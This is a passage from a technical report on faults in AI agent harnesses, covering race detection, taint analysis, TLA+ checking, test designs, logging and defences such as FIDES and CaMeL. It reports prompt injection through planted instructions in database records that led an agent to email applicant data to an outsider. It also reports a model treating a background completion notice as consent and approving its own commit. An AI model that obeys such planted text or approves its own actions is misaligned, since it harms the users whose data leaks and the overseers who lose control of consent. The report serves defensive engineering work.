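RacerD's approach would be much less useful for a harness built on an event loop. Blackshear and colleagues say RacerD doesn't detect event races, which depend on the order in which a program handles events. In Node.js, a program's callbacks all run on one thread, so the fourth condition is never true, and a detector with the same conditions would miss the settle-once bug.

RacerD could miss the bug in a multithreaded harness too, because the bug can be an atomicity violation without a data race. Suppose one method takes a lock to check whether a call is settled, and another takes the same lock to mark it as settled. RacerD reports nothing because both accesses are locked, but a second result can still arrive between the check and the update.

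### Types that require an origin

A type checker can make the origin label compulsory, so that code without one doesn't compile. In this TypeScript example, an `OpenCall` contains a call id and the name of the tool that will produce the result:

```ts
class ToolResult {
    private constructor(private readonly call: OpenCall,
                        readonly text: string) {}

    static forCall(call: OpenCall, text: string) {
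        return new ToolResult(call, text);
    }
}

function addToConversation(result: ToolResult) { /* ... */ }

addToConversation("$15");                          // compiler error
addToConversation(ToolResult.forCall(c2, "$15"));  // accepted
```

The constructor is private, so code elsewhere has to supply an open call to create a result. The compiler can't check that it is the right call, so `ToolResult.forCall(c1, "$15")` compiles even though $15 is the price that `c2` looked up. The type limits this mistake to the places that use `forCall`, which a developer can review one by one. TypeScript removes its types during compilation, so the harness still has to check data from outside servers at runtime.

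A similar type could protect the user's authority. Only the code that handles typed input could create a `UserText`, and the function that builds user-role messages would accept nothing else. Passing a completion notice to that function would then cause a compiler error. Code that builds a user-role message without calling the function would bypass the check.

### Following tool output into a message

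Adding such types to an existing harness means changing a lot of code, whereas taint analysis can search the code as it is. The developer names the sources of untrusted data and the sinks it shouldn't reach, and the analysis reports any path from a source to a sink. It stops following a path at a barrier, which is a step that makes the data safe.

```js
const output = await runTool(call);                // source
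const notice = "Task finished:\n" + output;        // still tainted
messages.push({ role: "user", content: notice });  // sink
```

CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, already has a query that considers message roles. GitHub announced it for JavaScript and TypeScript in July, in *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026). The query reports untrusted user-provided values that reach a system prompt. BazookaMusic (2026) proposed it in *Prompt Injection queries* and explains that it can check the `role` beside a message's content. A companion query covers user-role messages, but it has a low precision rating and isn't in the default sets, because developers often put users' input there on purpose.

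A taint analysis would find the completion notice above only if a harness developer added tool output as a source. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, similarly notes that taint analyses for JavaScript usually start from web requests, whereas analysing an agent also requires sources such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and the arguments a model writes.

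The developer would also have to define the sink as the ordinary text of a user message, rather than the whole message. In Anthropic's format, correctly structured tool results are inside user messages, so a query for any tool output there would report all of them.

The standard fix for these alerts, recommended in GitHub's *System prompt injection*, is to move the untrusted value from the system prompt to a user-role message. This is reasonable for text the user typed, but for tool output it would remove the alert by attributing the tool's text to the user, which is the problem this query is meant to find.

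BazookaMusic also adapted the queries for Python and ran them on open-source projects. In *Prompt injection detection for python* (2026), an AI model checked all 86 alerts against the projects' code. It judged 84 to be correct and one to be a real path with a safeguard that CodeQL hadn't recognised. The last was a false alarm, because CodeQL confused two classes named `GPT`.

A correct alert means only that untrusted text can reach the prompt, not that the program has a security bug. Of the 86 alerts, 83 were about user-role messages, and most of those traced text that a user had typed into a form or chat box. One collection of demonstration apps produced 38 of them. The check couldn't show how many paths the queries had missed.

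A few alerts were more serious. In the news reader NewsBlur, text from a web request reached the system prompt after only a length check. PostHog, an analytics product, received the transcript and summary of a recorded interview through a webhook, stored them in a database and later put them in a user-role message. This gave the interviewee's words the user's role, much as a badly labelled completion notice does with a tool's output.

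CodeQL could lose track of a background result before it reaches the conversation. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026), which tests CodeQL's taint tracking, explains that CodeQL follows data through ordinary JavaScript but needs explicit descriptions of how libraries pass it on. A background result may go through a job queue, another process or an output file, and if CodeQL has no description of one of those steps, it may report nothing.

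### Tools built for agent frameworks

Agent frameworks also hide connections that an analysis needs. For example, a developer may register a function as a tool and leave the framework to call it later, so no line of the developer's own code calls it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) lists several places where such connections can be hidden, including tool wrappers, functions registered at runtime and remote MCP tools. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds a graph of these dependencies because general-purpose tools such as CodeQL don't represent them directly.

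Precision can depend on how much of a project the tool reads. *λ_A* (2026) describes a checker that warns about incomplete agent configurations. Of its warnings, 54 per cent were correct when it read only the YAML configuration files, and 96 per cent were correct when it also read the Python code. A check for origin labels could have the same problem if one file assigns the call id and another chooses the message's role.

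Researchers have mostly built static analysis tools for other problems. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), which looks for loops that can repeat costly actions without limit, reviews earlier tools that check agents for properties such as workflow structure, permissions, tool effects and privacy leaks. The properties it lists do not include whether a late result reaches the right call. In Rashidi's survey of 39 papers on execution security, only one was mainly about static analysis, and it examined code that agents had written, not the harness.

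### Checking a small specification

Model checking can examine the timing faults that lint rules and race detectors miss. It checks a simplified description of a program, called a model (not a language model). TLA+ is a language for writing such descriptions, and a program called TLC checks them. *AgentRFC* (2026), which applies both to agent protocols, explains that a specification gives the starting state, the steps that can lead from one state to the next, and invariants that must be true in every reachable state.

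The settle-once bug takes only a few lines to describe. `Results` contains two possible results for one call, the tool's real output and the stand-in that the harness writes when the user presses Stop:

```
Init == /\ step = [r \in Results |-> "waiting"]
        /\ settled = FALSE
        /\ saved = 0

Start(r) == /\ step[r] = "waiting"
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![r] =
                          IF settled THEN "refused" ELSE "saving"]
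            /\ UNCHANGED <<settled, saved>>

Finish(r) == /\ step[r] = "saving"
             /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![r] = "saved"]
             /\ settled' = TRUE
             /\ saved' = saved + 1

Next == \E r \in Results : Start(r) \/ Finish(r)

AtMostOneResult == saved <= 1
```

A prime mark gives a variable's value after the step, `/\` means "and", and `\/` means "or". `Next` allows either result to take its next step at any time. (TLC normally reports a state with no next step as a deadlock. Here it only means that the harness has finished, so the developer should turn that check off.)

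This specification has 11 reachable states, and one of them breaks the invariant. TLC would report a shortest path to it, called a counterexample:

| Step | What happens | Real output | Stand-in | Settled? | Results saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The call is open | Waiting | Waiting | No | 0 |
| 1 | The user presses Stop, and the harness starts saving the stand-in | Waiting | Saving | No | 0 |
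| 2 | The real output arrives, and the harness starts saving it too | Saving | Saving | No | 0 |
| 3 | The first save ends | Saving | Saved | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | The second save ends | Saved | Saved | Yes | 2 |

The steps can occur in six orders, and four of them save two results. A test that always lets one save finish before the next result arrives would never find the fault. If `Start` marks the call as settled before the save begins, the specification has nine reachable states, and none of them has two results.

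A specification covers only what its author includes. `AtMostOneResult` would also be true of a harness that never saved anything, so the developer needs a second property that requires every call to eventually get a result. To find out what happens when a save fails, the developer would have to add a failed save to the specification as a possible step.

The number of states grows quickly as calls and messages are added, so developers set limits. *TraceFix* (2026), which checks how agents coordinate, limits the length of each message queue. TLC tries every interleaving within those limits and reports any run that would exceed them. Small limits can still reveal faults. Khan found an example of each of the four anomalies described earlier with two agents and at most four operations.

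A counterexample shows a fault in the specification, which may not match the code. *AgentRFC* therefore replays its counterexamples against working software, and *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) tries to reproduce its findings in real development kits. If TLC finds no counterexample, the code may still contain a mistake that the specification leaves out. Khan reduced this risk by proving that three small Rust runtimes follow their specifications, but such proofs take much more work than writing a page of TLA+.

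### Choices made by the language model

The harness's code doesn't determine which tools the model will call, or in what order. The reordering fault in LangGraph's `ToolNode`, for example, appeared only when the model put several calls in one reply. An analysis that allowed for any order would report many combinations that never occur. Labelling risky pairs of tools in advance has the opposite weakness of reporting too few, and the monitor in *Mind the Gap* missed most of the vulnerable sequences this way.

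Static analysis can't predict how a model will interpret a message. Khan's specifications assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but real models often don't. If the same harness code sent Claude the same notice twice, Claude might wait for the user one time and approve its own commit the other. But static analysis can check whether text written by the model can reach the code that grants permission. A taint query with the model's replies as its source and the permission function as its sink could flag a harness that searches the conversation for a "yes". The query would not flag a harness that lets the model commit without asking permission.

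## What can be found by testing and monitoring?

When developers run a harness, they can see which tools the model calls instead of predicting them. But each run shows only one order of events, usually a harmless one. Developers can search a recorded run for events that could have happened in the opposite order, or they can force other orders. To trace faults that these methods miss, they need a log that records where each result came from.

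### Finding races in a recorded run

A dynamic race detector for event-driven programs works in three steps:

1. It records which event handlers ran, what data each one read or changed, and what caused each handler to run.
2. It builds the happens-before order from that record. For example, the code that sends a request happens before the handler that receives the reply.
3. It reports every pair of accesses to the same data in which at least one is a write and neither handler happens before the other.

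EventRacer applies this method to web pages and Android apps. *Finding Bugs in Event-Driven Applications*, by Raychev, Bielik and colleagues, gives the example of a page with two images. When the first image loads, a handler sets a variable to "Hi!". When the second loads, another handler displays the variable. The images can load in either order, so the user may see "undefined" instead. EventRacer can report this race even if the images loaded in the intended order during the recording, because nothing forces the handlers to run in that order.

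The method also covers the settle-once bug, which RacerD's conditions would miss in Node.js. One result's handler checks whether the call is settled, and the other result's handler marks it as settled. Neither handler caused the other to run, so the detector reports a race. However, it can only do so if both results occur in the recording, so it misses the bug if nobody presses Stop during the recording and no stand-in result is produced.

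The detector would still report a race after the developer fixed the bug by marking the call as settled before saving, because either result could still arrive first. The harness would now correctly refuse the second result, though. Chang, Dou and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Atomicity Violations for Event-Driven Node.js Applications*, look for groups of events that the developer expected to run without interruption. That is closer to the real fault, because another result can arrive between the check and the mark only in the faulty version.

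Harmless reports of this kind are common. Raychev and colleagues classified 314 EventRacer reports from websites. About 25 per cent were harmful, 17 per cent were harmless, and 58 per cent involved data that the program used to coordinate its handlers, such as a flag showing that a page is ready. EventRacer already leaves out races that such a flag stops from causing trouble. According to the conference Strange Loop, this filtering is key to reducing false alarms.

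The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. *Detecting JavaScript Races that Matter* reports 19 harmful races, 621 benign races and two false positives across 26 websites. The benign races were real, so they don't count as false positives, but they outnumbered the harmful ones by about 33 to 1.

Race detectors for Node.js have become faster. *NodeRT* (2023) simplifies the happens-before structure to a tree of asynchronous calls, which it uses to rule out most pairs of handlers quickly. It found all the known races in its test applications and nine harmful ones that were previously unknown. An earlier detector, NRace, found three of those nine and took 64 times as long on average.

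### Forcing events into another order

A schedule fuzzer runs the program repeatedly and changes the order of events each time. It can produce the failure itself, which is more convincing than a warning that two accesses are unordered. *Node.fz* (Davis, Thekumparampil and Lee, 2017) presents a fuzzer for Node.js that randomly rearranges waiting events. The fuzzer reproduced known bugs more often than unmodified Node.js did.

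A fuzzer can cause false alarms if it forces events into an order that couldn't occur in real use. *NodeRacer* avoids many of these by using happens-before relations to choose which events to postpone. It adds code to the application without changing Node.js, and was more likely to find race errors than a leading fuzzer. It can also help explain flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.

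A fuzzer might delay the widget lookup until the gadget lookup has finished. This would expose a harness that matches results to calls by position, provided the test checks that the widget received the right price.

### How many runs are enough?

Random reordering can take a long time to find a bug. Suppose a fault appears only if one tool's code completes twenty steps before another tool's code begins. If the scheduler picks between the two with equal probability before each step, the fault appears in about one in a million runs (1/2^20).

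*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt et al., 2010) introduced probabilistic concurrency testing, which randomizes only the threads' initial priorities and the points where priorities change. The scheduler assigns the *n* threads a random priority order and always runs the highest-priority thread that can run. At *d* − 1 randomly chosen points among the program's *k* steps, it lowers the running thread's priority below that of every thread it has not yet lowered.

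Here *d* is the depth of the bug, meaning the smallest number of ordering conditions that are enough to trigger it. The example with twenty steps has depth 1, because it is enough for one tool's last step to come before the other's first. Many atomicity violations have depth 2, because another operation must start after the first step and finish before the second. The chance that one run triggers a bug of depth *d* is at least

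1 / (*n* · *k*^(*d*−1))

The factor 1/*n* comes from the random priorities, and each priority change adds a factor of 1/*k* because it must happen at the right step. For the example with twenty steps and two tools, the guarantee is one run in two.

With three threads, twenty steps and a bug of depth 2, the chance is at least 1/60. The chance of missing the bug in *N* independent runs is then at most (59/60)^*N*, which falls below 5 per cent at 179 runs. The number of runs grows quickly with the depth of the bug:

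| Threads | Steps | Depth | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 1/3 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 1/60 | 179 |
| 3 | 200 | 2 | 1/600 | 1,796 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 1/1,200 | 3,594 |

These are minimum chances, and the real ones can be higher. The settle-once specification in the previous section has two results, at most four steps and a bug of depth 2, so the guaranteed minimum is 1/8, but counting the possible choices gives an actual chance of 1/4.

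The guarantee rests on several assumptions, and an ordinary harness breaks most of them:

- **The scheduler controls the order of every step.** Tools on other machines and the model's own service finish when they finish.
- **The same input and order always produce the same behaviour.** A model may reply differently to the same request.
- **The number of threads and steps has a known limit.** The model decides how many tools to call and when to stop.
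- **Runs are independent.** Files left behind by one run can affect the next.
- **A check recognises the failure.** Swapped prices look normal unless the test knows the right answers in advance.

The guarantee also covers only bugs that depend on order, so it doesn't help with notices sent in the user's role.

### Replacing the model with a script

A scripted provider removes most of the uncontrolled behaviour from a test. In Joshi's tests, each script lists one answer for each request the harness will send. An answer can be a complete reply, an error, silence, or a stream that stalls or breaks off after a set number of pieces. A simulated clock replaces the real one, so minutes of waiting take milliseconds, and every random number is fixed at one half.

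Some of Joshi's tests control timing with gates. The provider holds a reply until the test opens a named gate, which the test does after a particular event. A test that waited 100 milliseconds instead would depend on the speed of the machine. Developers can also use gates for tools. Five tools can finish in only 120 orders, so a test can try them all. For longer tests, the random scheduler described above can choose which gate to open next.

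Small sources of variation can remain. Joshi found that parallel results finished in a different order from run to run, so the recordings list them by call id instead. Another test was unreliable because it treated two events in the same millisecond as if one had followed the other. Numbering the events in sequence fixed this.

Developers also need evidence that the tests can fail. Joshi planted mistakes in a copy of the harness, and one of them, swapping two parallel results, made 20 test scripts fail. Fault scripts, which cause failures, were also much better at reaching unusual code. The function that runs a turn had 62 places where it could end a step or the turn. The 150 fault scripts reached 61 of them, while a separate set of 65 scenarios reached only 16. But coverage was uneven, since 114 of the fault scripts' 187 runs used the same message format.

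### Five tests for a harness

The pseudocode below adapts Joshi's tests to the failures described in this report. `finish` opens a tool's gate and supplies its output. `effects` lists the changes tools have made outside the harness, and `next_request` is what the harness next sends to the scripted provider. Checking the request matters because the screen may be correct when the model's copy is wrong.

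**The second call finishes first.**

```
the model requests c1 (widget price) and c2 (gadget price)
finish c2 with "$15"
finish c1 with "$12"
check next_request.results == [c1: "$12", c2: "$15"]
```

A harness that matches results by position fails the test because it assigns $15 to `c1`. The test also rejects a harness that matches by id but stores results in the order they finish, to protect models that can't read the ids. For tools that must take effect in order, the test should also check `effects`, because LangGraph's `ToolNode` would pass if only the results were checked.

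**A result arrives after Stop.**

```
the model requests c1, a command that ignores the signal to stop
press Stop
finish c1 with "file written"
check that no request has followed Stop
the user sends "Carry on"
check that next_request has exactly one result for c1
check that next_request reports that c1 wrote the file
```

The last check is needed because a harness can keep exactly one result and still give the model false information, as Joshi's did with aborted commands. The correction can come in a separate message. Joshi recommends pressing Stop at every phase of a turn, and repeated the test thirty times at two of those phases to catch race conditions. One stop test still failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause is unknown.

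**The process dies between results.**

```
the model requests the commands c1, c2 and c3
finish c1, then c2
kill the harness while c3 is running
restart the harness and resume the conversation
check that c1 and c2 have their real results, in that order
check that c3 says "outcome unknown, check before repeating"
check that effects contains each command at most once
```

The scripted provider and the list of effects must be kept outside the harness's process, or they will be lost when that process ends. The final check catches a harness that automatically repeats `c3`, which could send an email or make a payment twice.

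**A completion arrives twice.**

```
background tasks t1 and t2 are running
t1 finishes with "212 tests passed"
the model replies to the notice
the same completion for t1 arrives again
t2 finishes with "212 tests passed"
check that next_request has one notice for t1 and one for t2
```

The two tasks have identical output to catch harnesses that remove duplicates by comparing text, which would drop the second task's result. Harnesses should compare task ids instead. Joshi describes a rule with the same weakness, which blocks a message between agents if its text repeats within about ten minutes. The rule stops agents from triggering each other in a loop, but it also blocks legitimate repeats. The test counts notices within a single request because many harnesses resend the whole conversation with each request, so a correct notice also appears in every later one.

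**A notice arrives while a question is open.**

```
the model asks "Shall I commit this?" and the turn ends
background task t1 finishes
the model writes "Yes, go ahead and commit!" and requests a commit
check that effects contains no commit
check that the refusal says nobody was there to approve it
```

The script makes the model behave as Claude did in nathell's case, and the harness should still refuse the commit. Under Joshi's rules, a turn counts as watched only if a message marked as coming from the person started it, and the harness must refuse anything that needs approval during an unwatched turn. A second version of the test should open an approval dialog instead of asking in text, then check that the notice leaves the dialog unanswered.

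#### Measuring a real model's habits

The last test can't show how often a real model invents an approval. That requires many runs with the real model, because a small number can mislead. Joshi tried to stop a small model from writing its closing message twice. The model repeated the message in 3 of 10 runs with no change, in 5 of 10 with an instruction against it, and in 4 of 10 when Joshi also reworded the tool's result. These differences are too small to show whether the instructions had any effect. A rule in the display code removed the duplicates in all ten runs.

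Anthropic's statement that no human input has occurred similarly changes what the model reads, so it needs the same kind of measurement. If false approvals occurred in one session in a hundred, a developer would need to examine 299 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

### Detectors with a proof

Tests cover failures that someone anticipated, while a detector that searches recordings can find the same faults in sessions that nobody scripted. Khan wrote detectors for the four anomalies described earlier and used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust code, to prove them sound and complete. A sound detector reports an anomaly only when the recording satisfies that anomaly's formal definition, and a complete detector reports it every time the recording does.

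The formal definition of stale generation covers some harmless cases. If one agent changes a file and then changes it back between another agent's read and write, the detector still reports the change.

The proof for causal cascades covers a broader condition than the anomaly itself. Many recordings don't show which operations the system cancelled, so the detector reports any value that an agent read but no recorded operation had written. The detector is complete for that condition, but some of its reports aren't real cascades, for example when the value was there before the recording began.

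Khan first ran the detectors on 700 artificial recordings, drawn from seven scenarios. Four scenarios contained a planted anomaly and three were controls. The next test used 300 live sessions, in which agents running GPT-4o worked together through AutoGen. A later experiment repeated the three workloads under the same unprotected conditions:

| Workload | How the agents share data | Stale generation, first 100 sessions | Stale generation, repeat of 100 sessions |
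|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-review | Two agents read the same document before either writes | 100% | 100% |
| Triage | Three agents handle a ticket in turn, with some overlap | 35% | 33% |
| Plan-execute | One agent writes a plan, then another carries it out | 1% | 0% |

The detectors gave consistent results in the repeat, but the rates are weak evidence of how often the anomaly occurs in ordinary use. Khan cautions that the workloads with the highest and lowest rates were engineered to produce or suppress the anomaly. In the paper's list of limitations, Khan describes all three rates as engineered.

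A proven detector can also raise alarms about stale reads that don't change what an agent does, and many don't. In the edit-review sessions, only 30 per cent of the alarms concerned a read that affected the agent's decision. In a separate test, the new value changed the priority an agent gave a ticket in 150 of 200 pairs of old and new values. Khan suggests using the agent's role to estimate, for each alarm, how likely the stale read is to affect the outcome, so that the system can ignore those that are unlikely to.

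None of these detectors would find a result attached to the wrong call or a notice mistaken for consent, because their recordings include reads, writes and tools but not the call id or the source of an approval.

### What a production log has to record

When a user reports that an agent did something strange, the conversation alone may not explain why. The harness has to record the origin of each result at the time, because it can't always reconstruct the origin later. The fields below follow the four parts of the origin label.

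| Part | Fields to record | Question an investigator can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Session, number of the model's reply, call id, task id | Did a retry reuse an id, or did one call get two results? |
| Producer | Tool and version, process or agent id, server | Did the test program write this, or did a subagent summarise it? |
| Authority | What started the turn, whether a person typed the text, the id of any approval, the role sent to the model | Did the agent act on a person's consent or on a notice? |
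| Time | Version or hash of what the tool read, when it read it, when it finished, when the harness delivered the result | Had the source changed before the agent acted? |

Each entry should also have a sequence number and the number of the entry that caused it. These links let an investigator rebuild the happens-before order.

With this information, a monitor could find some failures by simple searches for calls with no final result or more than one, notices sent in the user's role, and approved actions whose approval has no link to a person. In the example of the four-minute test run, the log would connect the notice at 4:11 to call `c1` and show which version of the code the tests had read near the start.

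OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, provides some of these fields. It records each piece of work as a span, with a start time, an end time and usually a reference to the span that started it. A link can connect spans in different traces, such as a late notice and the call that launched the task. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for a tool's name and call id. The harness must add the version of the data and the source of the authority, since neither can be determined from the times of a tool call.

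A detector also needs the kind of information in Khan's recordings. Each entry includes the values the agent read, the tools available at the time of the read and at the time of the write, the order in which the agent requested its effects, and the order in which they happened. Without both orders, the log would not show the reordering in LangGraph, which was also missing from the conversation. The tools have to report when their effects happen, because the harness can record only when the tools return. Detecting causal cascades exactly also requires a log of which earlier operations an agent relied on and whether the system cancelled them. Khan's recording code was about 200 lines of Python.

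#### Recording what an agent has read

An agent can't be relied on to report which data it used. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that instead logs which version of the shared data each agent fetches from it. When an agent later saves its work, the server can check whether that data has since changed. In one example, two agents read a database design written for PostgreSQL, and another agent then switches the design to SQLite. The log shows that the first two were still working from the PostgreSQL version.

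In a test where agents planned data pipelines, the server recorded what the agents read without blocking any saves, and 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated view. A developer could use such a log to measure the problem before deciding whether to block saves.

The log records only what agents request from the server. On the main workload, requests made within a single step accounted for 26.1 per cent of the data the agents referred to, because a model can use anything still in its context from earlier steps. Keeping the log for the whole session raised coverage to 99.8 per cent of the data that agents said they had used. However, agents overstated their use, with 32 per cent of their claims judged false by an AI judge and 49 per cent by a human reviewer. After correcting for this, Khan estimates that the log covers less than 70 per cent of the data the agents actually used.

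#### Gaps that can't be filled later

Joshi's records from ordinary use show how missing fields limit an investigation. A script counted events in 872 chat logs covering about three weeks of one person's work and found 43 error messages. None had an error code, so their causes remain unknown. Messages about waiting appeared on the screen but were not logged. The harness had also started logging retries earlier than completed turns, so Joshi could only roughly compare the 38 retries with the 320 completed turns.

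## Which designs keep the origin attached, and what do they cost?

A result's origin is safest in the harness's own records, where the model can't lose or rewrite it. Each part of the origin label needs its own mechanism. For example, a call id links a result to its call but doesn't show whether a file has since changed.

### Call: a registry and futures

A registry is the harness's table of the calls it has issued, with each call's id, current state and final result. The harness creates a call's entry before the tool starts, so the entry always exists when the result arrives. It then applies the settle-once rule to every call.

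The main drawback is the extra work of handling calls that end abnormally, because each needs a truthful stand-in result. Joshi sorts the possible endings into 13 classes. Settling each call only once also keeps the earliest result even when it is false, as happened with the commands that finished after Joshi's harness had recorded them as aborted.

A registry also has to survive a restart. OpenRouter's SDK saves enough state to report a deferred task's status afterward and preserve its link to the call. But it keeps the full logs only in memory, so a restart erases much of the evidence of what the task did.

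Futures extend the registry to values that don't exist yet. A future is a named stand-in for a result that will arrive later. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, describe AsyncFC, a layer that adds futures to existing models and tools:

1. The model calls a tool, and AsyncFC immediately returns a future's id as the result.
2. The model continues, and can use that id as an argument in another call.
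3. AsyncFC holds the later call until the value exists, then inserts it.
4. Before one of the model's next replies, AsyncFC adds a message linking the future's id to its value. If the model can't continue without the value, it calls `await_future`.

In the earlier price example, the model could order a widget using the future from the widget lookup. The price would then pass from one tool to the other in code, so the model couldn't copy the gadget's price by mistake, though it could still choose the wrong future.

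AsyncFC also controls the order of calls. Developers can declare what each tool reads and writes, and calls that conflict run in the order the model requested them. A tool without a declaration runs alone, because it could read or write anything. If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels the calls that depended on it and reports the failed and cancelled calls to the model. If a declaration is incomplete, two conflicting calls could still overlap.

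Feng and colleagues tested AsyncFC on 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-5.6 Sol. AsyncFC finished 1.40 times as fast as an agent that ran its tools in sequence, and solved 79.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 79.0 per cent for the sequential agent. Ordinary parallel calls were only 1.04 times as fast as sequential calls. On web-search tasks with GPT-4o, AsyncFC was 1.26 times as fast. The researchers found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any test, although some tests used only about 30 workloads, too few to rule out a small loss.

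AsyncFC preserves the link between each finished value and its call, but it delivers the value in a user message, which gives tool output the user's role. A harness could keep the futures and deliver the values under another role, but Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

### Producer: metadata the harness sets itself

The harness starts each process and calls each server itself, so it can record which one produced an output without reading the output. It should never take the producer's name from the text, because a web page can contain an exact copy of a completion notice's tags. It should store the name in a separate field and escape any tags in the output.

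Results of work done outside the harness often arrive by webhook, and the harness has to check who sent them. The sender can sign each message with a secret key that it shares with the harness, which verifies the signature. The harness should also check that this sender was responsible for this task. Otherwise it could accept a genuine message from a payment service as the result of a legal review.

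A signature proves who sent a report but doesn't show that the report is true. A harness can likewise record that a subagent wrote "the tests pass", but that record doesn't show whether the subagent ran them. The harness could require the subagent to cite the id of the test call, then look up that call. Joshi tried ten other harnesses and reports, from memory, that none of them checks for claims with no matching tool call.

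Metadata can also miss some of the text that reaches the model. In OpenRouter's SDK, the model can read a running task's logs through the built-in `task` tool, but those reads don't trigger the hooks that run before and after other tools. A developer who relied on hooks to label results would leave those logs unlabelled.

### Authority: watched turns and consent

Card P5 in Joshi's catalogue sets out the rule behind the commit test in the previous section. The harness marks every message the person types, and a turn is watched only if it began with a marked message. Scheduled tasks, webhooks and completion notices start unwatched turns, in which the harness refuses anything that needs approval.

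The mark applies to a single turn, because otherwise one typed message would make the whole chat count as watched. Text written by the harness is unwatched by default, except for a short list of messages that continue an earlier turn, such as the prompt sent after a restart. If the person types during an unwatched turn, the message starts a new, watched turn, and the one already running stays unwatched.

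Card P9 adds that text from web pages, tools or other agents never counts as the person's consent. Together, the two rules would have blocked the commit in nathell's case, unless nathell's settings already allowed commits without asking.

The drawbacks mostly affect automation. A nightly job can't pause for a person's answer, so its owner must write rules in advance for everything it may do. Joshi gives the example of an overnight job in a permissive mode that reaches a usage limit. When it resumes, it has fewer permissions and can run only the commands that a rule allows.

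Joshi accepts that a helper's reply can arrive during a watched turn, because the person's task may depend on it, so a request planted in that reply can still influence the model. Joshi marks both of P5's main clauses as Believed, so the evidence for them is weaker than for P9's rule on consent, which passed its tests.

### Authority: labels enforced in code

Consent rules protect actions that need approval. Information-flow control goes further by labelling every piece of data and checking the labels before each important action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft whose labels record whether data is trusted and who may see it.

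Labels combine when data is mixed. If a conversation contains nine trusted messages and one untrusted web page, the whole conversation is labeled untrusted, because the page may influence anything the model writes next. A policy engine outside the model can then block any email the model tries to send from that conversation.

This rule would soon block most useful work if it applied to everything. FIDES therefore stores untrusted output in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the model needs information from the output, a separate model without tools reads it and answers in a fixed format. For a test run, that format could be a single true-or-false value, which leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction. But a coding agent that has to read the error messages before fixing a bug would need much more text.

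With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. When neither agent had policy checks, the hiding mechanism lowered task completion by 6.3 per cent compared with a basic agent. With policies enforced on both, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent, 8 per cent more with GPT-4o and 16 per cent more with OpenAI's o1, because it kept more of its context trusted.

These labels don't establish which call a result answers. Costa and colleagues' model assumes that each result belongs to the call just before it, though they note that real systems use ids. An asynchronous harness that uses these labels would need an underlying registry to match results to calls.

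CaMeL separates instructions from data more strictly. One model, which never sees tool output, turns the person's request into a short program that calls the tools. Another model processes the output but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new tool call.

CaMeL can also check a value's labels before passing it to a tool. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model that includes a version of CaMeL, security depends on the labels during that check, not the labels at the end of the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the original CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

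#### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that data can lose its origin when it passes between agents that each use CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants. A database agent returned the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinator treated the records as data, but included their summary in its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and sent the email to the outsider.

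Every agent had followed its own rules, but the text lost its label when it passed from one agent to another. A completion notice that copies a subagent's report into a user-role message causes the same kind of loss.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Separate use probably did so well because few of the benchmark's attacks exploited this gap, since the attack designed to exploit it succeeded. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this reduction tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

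### Time: versions, locks and retries

A harness can protect against stale results by recording the version of everything a tool reads, then comparing those versions with the current ones when the agent acts. The comparison and the action must be a single atomic step, or the data could change between them.

Databases have two standard ways to do this. With locking (usually two-phase locking), a program reserves each item before using it and keeps the reservation until it finishes. With optimistic concurrency control, a program works without reservations. Just before it saves, the database checks whether anything the program read has changed. If so, the program discards its work and starts again.

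S-Bus, the server that logs what each agent fetches, uses the optimistic method. It refuses a save if the agent's data is out of date, and the agent must read again. In the data-pipeline test described earlier, turning this check on cut the saves that relied on an outdated view from 590 of 639 to none of 638. In a separate stress test across S-Bus, PostgreSQL and Redis, Khan counted 427,308 refused saves and no lost updates. The systems refused about 90 per cent of all attempts, so under heavy contention agents had to repeat most of their saves. Since none of the three lost an update, the test also suggests that a developer with an ordinary database may not need a special server for this protection.

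The check can't stop agents from contradicting each other. When several agents wrote to one shared text, an AI judge found contradictions in every result with the check on and in 85.6 per cent with it off. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including those that conflicted.

#### Why minutes-long model calls strain both methods

A database usually holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent that holds one while the model runs can block everything else that needs it for minutes. Retrying is also expensive because it means paying to run the model again.

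Agents also read widely, often searching a whole repository before changing one line. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes, and other people change each file once an hour on average. The chance of a conflict is 28 per cent if the agent has read one file, as in the earlier table, and 1 − exp(−10/3), or 96 per cent, if it has read ten. For a transaction that reads the same ten files but lasts five milliseconds, the chance is about one in 70,000.

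Both methods also assume that the system can hold back or undo a write. An agent repairing a live server has to make a change to see its effect, and an agent can't undo an email it has sent.

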